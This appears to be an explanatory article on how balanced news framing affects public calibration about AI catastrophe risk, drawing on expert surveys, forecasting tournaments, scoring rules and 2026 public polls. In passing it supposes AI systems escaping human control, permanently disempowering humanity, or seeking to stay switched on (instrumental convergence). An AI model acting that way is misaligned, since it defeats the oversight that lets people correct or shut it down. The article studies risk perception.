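# How balanced framing of AI catastrophe affects public calibration about risk

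## What do balanced framing and calibration mean?

AI catastrophe covers outcomes in which artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large share of humanity, drives it extinct or permanently takes control from humans. The idea, once a fringe topic, is now part of mainstream scientific and policy debate, and informed people disagree widely about how likely it is. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

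Balanced framing means any presentation that gives more than one side of a question. Journalists, scientists and officials usually try to be fair to both sides when they write about disputes like the one over AI catastrophe. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance will happen. Whether balanced framing improves calibration about AI catastrophe depends on which kind of balance a writer chooses, and on what could count as a good estimate for an event that has never happened.

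### Four ways to balance one story

Imagine a reporter covering a parliamentary hearing on AI. One draft gives two witnesses equal time:

> Members of parliament heard two views on Tuesday about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Professor A put the chance this century at 30% and asked for a halt to the largest training runs. Professor B put it at zero, arguing that nothing like it has ever happened, that nobody can name the mechanism, and that talk of doom draws attention away from the harms AI does today.

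The witnesses are invented, but sceptics do make Professor B's three arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists all of them. Equal-time balance gives two opposing views the same space, regardless of how many experts or how much evidence supports each. It comes from a newsroom norm, and one much-quoted definition of that norm is giving both sides "roughly equal attention". *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) traces the norm to Anglo-American journalism in the first half of the twentieth century.

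Terzian explains how a sensible lay reader can go wrong. If a respected outlet gives Professor B a platform, that is some evidence that B is credible. If it presents the dispute, that is some evidence that the dispute is still live, and when credible people disagree, the most likely explanation is that the facts do not settle the question. A reader who cannot judge the science has little else to go on, so it is reasonable to suspend judgment or to split the difference between A and B, which gives 15%.

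Equal-time balance becomes false balance when the evidence or expert opinion lies heavily on one side. Terzian's example is a 2018 BBC local radio debate on the question "Is climate change real?", at a time when 97% of scientists agreed that it was. AI catastrophe fits that pattern badly. No comparable majority stands behind any one number, so inviting Professor B is not false balance in itself. The pairing can still mislead readers about where opinion lies, because neither 30% nor zero is a typical answer. A second draft keeps the witnesses and adds a count:

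> Neither figure is typical. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and half of the experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%.

This is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence or count that shows the audience what most experts think or most evidence supports. In an experiment by Northwestern University researchers, a reminder of the scientific consensus on climate change reduced the weight that readers gave to deniers (Northwestern University, 2022). The AI version moves the reader from 15% down toward 3%. But it counts opinions that rest on much less evidence than climate science does, and the writer has to choose whose opinions to count. In the same tournament, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report both figures in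 *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), consider neither reliable. The threshold for catastrophe also matters. The survey quoted above covered permanent disempowerment along with extinction, while the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10% of the world's population.

An editorial writer might balance the story differently:

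> AI could wipe out humanity this century, and parliament should prepare for it. Sceptics reply that nothing like it has ever happened, but the same was true of nuclear weapons in 1944. They add that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms, but a regulator can address both.

A two-sided message reports considerations against its own conclusion, whether or not it answers them. This one answers them, so it raises the reader's estimate of the risk, perhaps by a lot, since it gives no number to limit the increase. A sceptic could write a message that is also two-sided but presents Professor A's worries, answers them, and pushes the reader's estimate toward zero.

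The last draft is a list:

> What AI may bring: new medicines, cheaper tutoring, less drudgery. What it may cost: jobs, privacy and, some researchers warn, human survival.

Some balanced texts present AI's good outcomes alongside its bad ones, which is relevant to whether AI is worth having. They don't tell readers how likely extinction is, and readers who see it listed beside job losses may infer that the two are about equally likely. So a finding that "balanced" coverage raised or lowered concern is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of text the participants read.

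### Calibration, accuracy, resolution and worry

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gave the definition that most later work follows. A person is calibrated if, over the long run and for each probability they give, the share of statements that turn out true equals that probability. Someone who gives statements an 80% probability is overconfident if 70% of them turn out true and underconfident if 95% do. Someone who gives 70% to a single statement that turns out false may still have judged well. But if they give 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, they have judged badly.

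In the research Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, but most other people were not. When participants gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to what happens in each case. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), therefore treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check", which forecasts of very different quality can pass.

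Worry differs from a probability estimate because it depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it seems. Two people who both estimate a 5% chance may worry to different degrees. Worry also can't be checked against an observed frequency. An article that makes readers more worried may leave their probability estimates unchanged, or move them closer to or further from the evidence. Most studies of balanced messages measured worry, trust or perceived agreement among experts, and none of these measures shows by itself whether anyone's estimate improved.

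### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In the modern form for yes-or-no events, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out, it is

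$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier summed over "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scale ran to 2.)

Suppose ten events are each forecast at 10%, and one of them happens. The squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for that event and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The errors add up to 0.90, so the score, which is their average, is 0.09. The score also equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty in the events themselves, which is the share that happened times the share that did not. Forecasting papers often call the calibration error "reliability", as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) does.

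| Ten forecasts | Events that happen | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All at 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All at 10% | 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Two at 50%, eight at 0% | 1 (one of the two) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is as perfectly calibrated as the one who said 10% throughout and saw one event, but scores better because this forecaster could better tell which events were likely. In the top row, the score is excellent even though the forecasts were too high, because a period in which nothing happens is easy to predict. Brier scores therefore compare people fairly only when they answer the same questions. Ten questions are also far too few to judge calibration, because a forecaster whose 10% is exactly right will see none of the ten events happen about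 35% of the time.

Under this score, where lower is better, people can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, 0.10 by saying zero and 0.13 by saying 30%.

### Why nobody can score a single catastrophe

Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and 2100 arrives without one. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the evidence shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.1, the likelihood ratio. An observer who began with no preference between the two should now favour the first by about 52 to 48. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need 32 such independent deadlines to pass without a catastrophe.

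If the catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the person who said 10% over the person who said 1%. But extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could score them, but they would have only one event to go on and would have to rank a forecaster who had said 90% above both.

Even when an event recurs, it can take a long time to show which forecaster is more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) simulated these elections, which are held every four years, under generous assumptions. When the favourite's true chance was always 89%, a forecaster who knew this needed 2,588 years of elections to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who said 85%.

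Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that overestimates of tiny risks are undetectable in practice. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one of them never goes below 1%. By their calculation, each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to lead on the Brier score. The number is so large because the two forecast different events, and chance differences between those events outweigh the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, with the other assumptions unchanged, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts each would be enough, or roughly a thousand if all the events had true chances below 1%. Still, nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts about catastrophes, and a forecaster's record on less severe rare events would be only indirect evidence about their forecasts of AI catastrophe.

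### What can stand in for a score

To find out whether a message improved people's estimates, researchers have to use indirect measures, the most natural being each person's record on related questions that do resolve. The largest test so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the reporter's count. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters, who had given lower estimates of extinction from AI than domain experts, did worse on AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, they had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the domain experts. This does little to support the higher extinction estimates, because predicting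 an AI's mathematics results is a different task from predicting whether people will lose control of it, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

We can check whether a person's forecasts are coherent without knowing the outcomes. A coherent forecaster's estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2050 cannot exceed their estimate for 2100, and neither can exceed their estimate of the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2100. Even experts, as a group, give answers that are hard to reconcile. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Slow adoption might explain part of this 69-year gap.

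Coherence is a weak test, because someone who answers one in a billion to every question passes it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) raises a further problem with estimates built up from many steps. If people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises lowers the product, even when the argument is the same one divided into more steps. Three premises at 90% each multiply to 73%, and six to 53%.

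A researcher can also compare a reader's estimate with the spread of informed opinion. This would identify a reader who gets 15% from the two professors and mistakes it for the expert view. The test is weak for AI, because expert estimates range from 0% to 100% and the median can reflect a bias that most of the experts share. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI language models the researchers' survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they may simply have absorbed the same number from much the same training text.

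Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for how closely they predicted the other group's median forecast. In a randomised test on questions that did resolve, these forecasters were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes adding such measures to ordinary scores for long-range risks. However, forecasters can all score well by converging on a lazy answer, or by leaving out something that only they know. Karger and colleagues' answer is to use large teams of people who have reputations to protect. This is less convincing for AI catastrophe, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, forecasters have little evidence on which to converge and can now look up the published medians from earlier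 tournaments.

The remaining substitute is a sensible response to new evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then learns a fact that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their estimate should rise to about 18%. People should also not expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes this as the martingale property: given what is known today, the expected value of tomorrow's probability equals today's. A reader whose estimate rises after every alarming article and falls after every reassuring one, when neither contains anything new, fails this test.

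This standard suits experiments on balanced framing better than the others, since the experimenter controls what participants read and can ask for their estimates before and after. But it requires agreement on how strong the new evidence is, which is much of what the two professors disagree about. It also doesn't account for the starting point, so a reader who begins at one in a million and updates correctly on the same fact meets the standard by ending at two in a million.

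## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Readers without a good starting estimate of their own can use experts' estimates, but these range from well under 1% to 25% and beyond. The newest large set comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

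The panel estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or outperforms the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

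Each of these figures assumes a particular pace of progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and uses the slow figures otherwise, would put the risk at about 4% by 2100, and a 75% chance would raise that to 8%. The panel's own view of the pace is hard to determine. In the project's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for events, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities. It revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic noticed the mistake.

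Other groups give very different numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey linked to a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so these estimates cover every cause.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025. Experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners,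 most of them current or former government staff.

Many of the numbers in news stories still come from two older studies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports separate medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

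| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Event and deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP's AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years; by 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow progress: median 0.08%, 1%, 2%. Rapid progress: 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
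| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners | AI-caused catastrophe kills over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm by 2030, from AI with "dangerous capabilities" | Mean 21.5% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
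| Hadshar, June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 12% and 2.13% |
| Hadshar, June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | Median 3% and 0.38% |

### How the sample, threshold and wording move the figure

Estimates depend on who is surveyed, which is easiest to see when different groups answer nearly the same question. AI safety leaders and AI researchers both estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the safety leaders' median was up to five times as high. People who think the risk is small seldom choose to work on it, so a gathering of safety leaders leaves out most sceptics. Safety leaders may also know the arguments better. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher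 probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could be because studying the subject reveals a real danger, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

The tournament provides weak evidence in the other direction. For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rated participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts, and those who did best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put the chance of AI killing 10% of humanity by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts at this mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply know well.

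The same experts give different probabilities depending on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, but at most a 5% chance of one that kills a tenth of the world by then. Practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave a median chance of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, yet a majority put the chance of extinction by AI within 50 years below 1%, so most of them evidently think humans could survive losing control of an AI.

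The Delphi study sets the lowest threshold for "catastrophic". It counts a million deaths, about an 800th of the LEAP threshold, or a purely financial loss of $100 billion, roughly five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. The estimated chances of catastrophe from environmental harm, inequality and unemployment each remain above 10% even if governments and companies take "pragmatic" precautions. Saeri and colleagues attribute their much higher figures to this lenient threshold; the tournament's ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. They also warn against treating the probabilities as measured frequencies, or combining them into a high chance of at least one catastrophe, since the risks are probably correlated. A headline saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 would be accurate under the study's definition but would badly mislead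 anyone who took it to mean extinction.

The estimate also depends on which average is used. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull upward. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, while the mean was 9%.

Wording has a smaller effect, but it is clear in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 38% put at least 10% on the worst outcome. When the researchers asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, using one of three wordings for each participant, the share giving at least 10% rose to between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

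The share was highest for the wording that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. It was 47% for a broader wording about any "future AI advances". Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so a group with coherent views should have given the narrower event a lower probability or the same one. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture, but different people answered the two versions, and the four-point gap could be chance.

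Estimates also go out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026, LEAP experts raised their expectations of AI's impact on society within nine months of first giving them. But higher expectations of AI do not always bring higher estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

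### What drives the disagreement

If the experts differed only over how soon powerful AI will arrive, they should converge once they assume the same date. They come only a little closer. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers told participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, while that of AI experts rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high. (The follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

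Most of the gap therefore concerns what powerful AI would do, and how well people could respond. *Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers have appeared. The researchers used AI language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk and compare the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones. Opposing speakers differed over forecasts and over cause and effect, but rarely over present facts.

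One pair in that analysis is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's AI in much the same way. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that keeping a self-modifying system safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. LeCun's gradual approach makes sense if most failures are recoverable, but a good record so far offers little reassurance if even one may not be. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the language models had to infer unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions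 in the full set of interviews.

Sceptics on the tournament teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others cited engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote populations applies more strongly to extinction than to the death of a tenth of humanity, which may be one reason the estimates for extinction are so much lower.

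In LEAP's written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before one killed 10% of the world's population. Expertise in machine learning gives no special authority on that political question.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as a possible agent with drives of its own. The least concerned respondents knew the least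 about AI safety ideas. Overall, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

Field suggests that better explanations of such ideas would help. They might, but the survey can't show that unfamiliarity causes doubt, because people who already think the danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. In the same survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some technical machine learning concepts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together concerned experts, who gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and sceptics, who gave it 0.12%. Long discussion changed neither group's views much.

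### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

The tournament is the best available check on whether any of these people can forecast accurately. From June to October 2022, 169 participants made individual forecasts, debated them in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their predictions. The organisers awarded prizes for good reasoning as well as accuracy. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI progress, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

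Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the world's best school students. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had achieved by 2024, so their errors were not a general bias against technological change.

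Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a class of 100, that would be about third from the bottom. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For human extinction, the rule would give a probability of zero every year and score well until an extinction happened.

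The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. This supports adding a count of expert opinion to a news story rather than only quoting two professors, at least for the kinds of questions that have resolved. The support is weaker for extinction, because short-run accuracy was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

### Is there a consensus to report?

The surveys fairly consistently suggest that AI researchers commonly see the risk of catastrophe as too large to ignore. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something about as bad, and this held for every question on the subject. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical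 AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

A smaller but substantial share of experts are less worried, even in some of the same surveys. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. More than half of the researchers who answered a related question from Grace and colleagues thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 64% rejected the claim that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Response rates also limit what we can conclude. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, although the organisers checked for response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

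Experts come close to agreeing that AI poses some serious risk, but they disagree widely about how large it is. Reporters overstate the evidence when they call AI catastrophe a scientific consensus, but the worry is too common among researchers to be called fringe.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving such numbers official weight. They argue that a well-founded probability can come from the record of similar events or from a tested theory of how the event happens. Insurers have records of car crashes, and astronomers have some of both for asteroid strikes. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, and averaging many personal judgements doesn't turn them into evidence. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because worried people are more likely to study the subject and because people are bad at judging very small probabilities. The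 tournament's survey of the public gives some support to the last point, since changing the form of the question shifted answers by several orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

A common reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, since a regulator that allows a powerful system onto the market has in effect decided that the danger is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some measures, such as stronger cyber defences, make sense at any estimate. This works for cheap measures with other benefits. But halting the largest training runs might be reckless economic policy if the risk is 0.01% and plainly sensible if it is 10%. That decision depends much more on the estimate, which the experts' disagreement makes unreliable.

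Another reply is that some conclusions hold despite the disagreement. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction by AI was eight times less likely than the AI experts did. But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among global risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked AI behind nuclear weapons only when they divided $50 billion from scratch, after the tournament. This suggests they saw AI as neglected compared with other dangers, a view one can accept without trusting any particular estimate.

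There is also evidence that the estimates could be too low. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and both LEAP's experts and the tournament's participants gave higher risks when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive. If they are still underestimating progress, their risk estimates are biased downward. It is unknown whether this error outweighs the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so the estimates could be too high or too low overall. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper by Murphy and colleagues, which presents precise, falsifiable forecasts as a remedy for vague public argument. This is compatible with his criticism of the risk estimates, because many of the panel's forecasts concern AI's abilities and adoption over a few years, so events will show who was right.

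If the surveys are good evidence, a reporter should say that most AI researchers see a real risk, give a median with its sample and threshold, and identify an estimate of zero as a minority position. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the reporter should leave out the percentages or present them purely as opinion, and use the space for arguments about what AI systems can do now, how a disaster would unfold and whether people could stop it.

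The evidence supports a mixture of the two. The surveys are reasonable evidence of what researchers believe and poor evidence of the true probability, and a short passage can say both:

In 2022 and 2023 surveys, most AI researchers who replied gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Many others think such fears are overstated. Nobody can check these figures. Other groups have given typical answers ranging from under 1% to 25%, partly because they were asked different questions.

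That is probably enough for a story about a cheap safety measure. In a story about a ban or a halt to training, the reporter also needs to explain why LeCun expects people to recover from AI's failures and why Yampolskiy expects a failure they can't recover from, because the case for such a costly policy depends largely on which of them is right.

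## How likely does the public think an AI catastrophe is?

In September 2026, estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, which had mostly circulated among experts, reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked for its rival OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at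 $2 trillion.

The coverage set Hubinger's figure beside others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The four figures are not directly comparable because Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, Axios quotes the others without a deadline, and Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people survive. Axios also pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

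Hubinger's estimate is high even among experts. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives AI at most a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even though that outcome is less severe than the one in his estimate and the deadline is later. His figure is much less unusual among people who work on AI safety. Someone who saw only the post could not know how his estimate compares with those of either group.

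Axios argues that researchers and the public interpret such numbers differently. Among researchers, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. It is reasonable for the public to be alarmed by the comparison. If Hubinger believes the risk is 10%, it calls for the caution people would show towards the plane, even if the evidence is thin. But his figure rests on personal judgement, unlike an aircraft engineer's, and many AI experts put the risk at about 1%.

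### What pollsters found afterwards

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

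CBS News and Quinnipiac University published polls later that month. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. Harming people is a far lower threshold than destroying humanity, so this result can't be compared directly with Politico's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% of Americans very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

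Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents. Much of the public's fear is therefore about human misuse rather than the loss of control that Hubinger described, and a poll that asks only about "AI" combines the two.

It is hard to tell how much the September episode changed opinion. One clue is that when Quinnipiac asked about daily life, 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good, little changed from March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of it a high priority. Neither October result measures how likely people think extinction is.

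YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares survey results from 2023 and 2026. Over that period, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The two groups started at about the same level and lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the evidence alone is unlikely to explain why they diverged. Party loyalty may be part of the reason, since President Trump, a Republican, has dismissed warnings about extinction. Liberals may also have turned against AI over jobs or data centres and let that influence their answers about extinction. The partisan gap is wider on AI's risks in general than on extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of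 Republicans called AI's risks very serious. When Politico asked about AI destroying humanity, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

### Why "concerned" and "some risk" are not probabilities

None of these pollsters asked people to estimate a probability. Questions about concern measure worry, and someone who gives extinction a 20% chance may still be unconcerned, perhaps because they expect it long after their lifetime or think nothing can be done. So Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that 73% of Americans expect extinction or that Americans put the chance at 73%.

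Question wording can also raise the figure. An earlier YouGov question began "How concerned, if at all, are you about", and a participant in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of the poll, thought this wording likely biased the results, though they considered YouGov reputable. Respondents who had never thought about the danger learn of it from the question and then have to say how much it worries them. "If at all" makes it easier to answer "not at all", but people may still feel that a pollster would not ask about a danger nobody took seriously.

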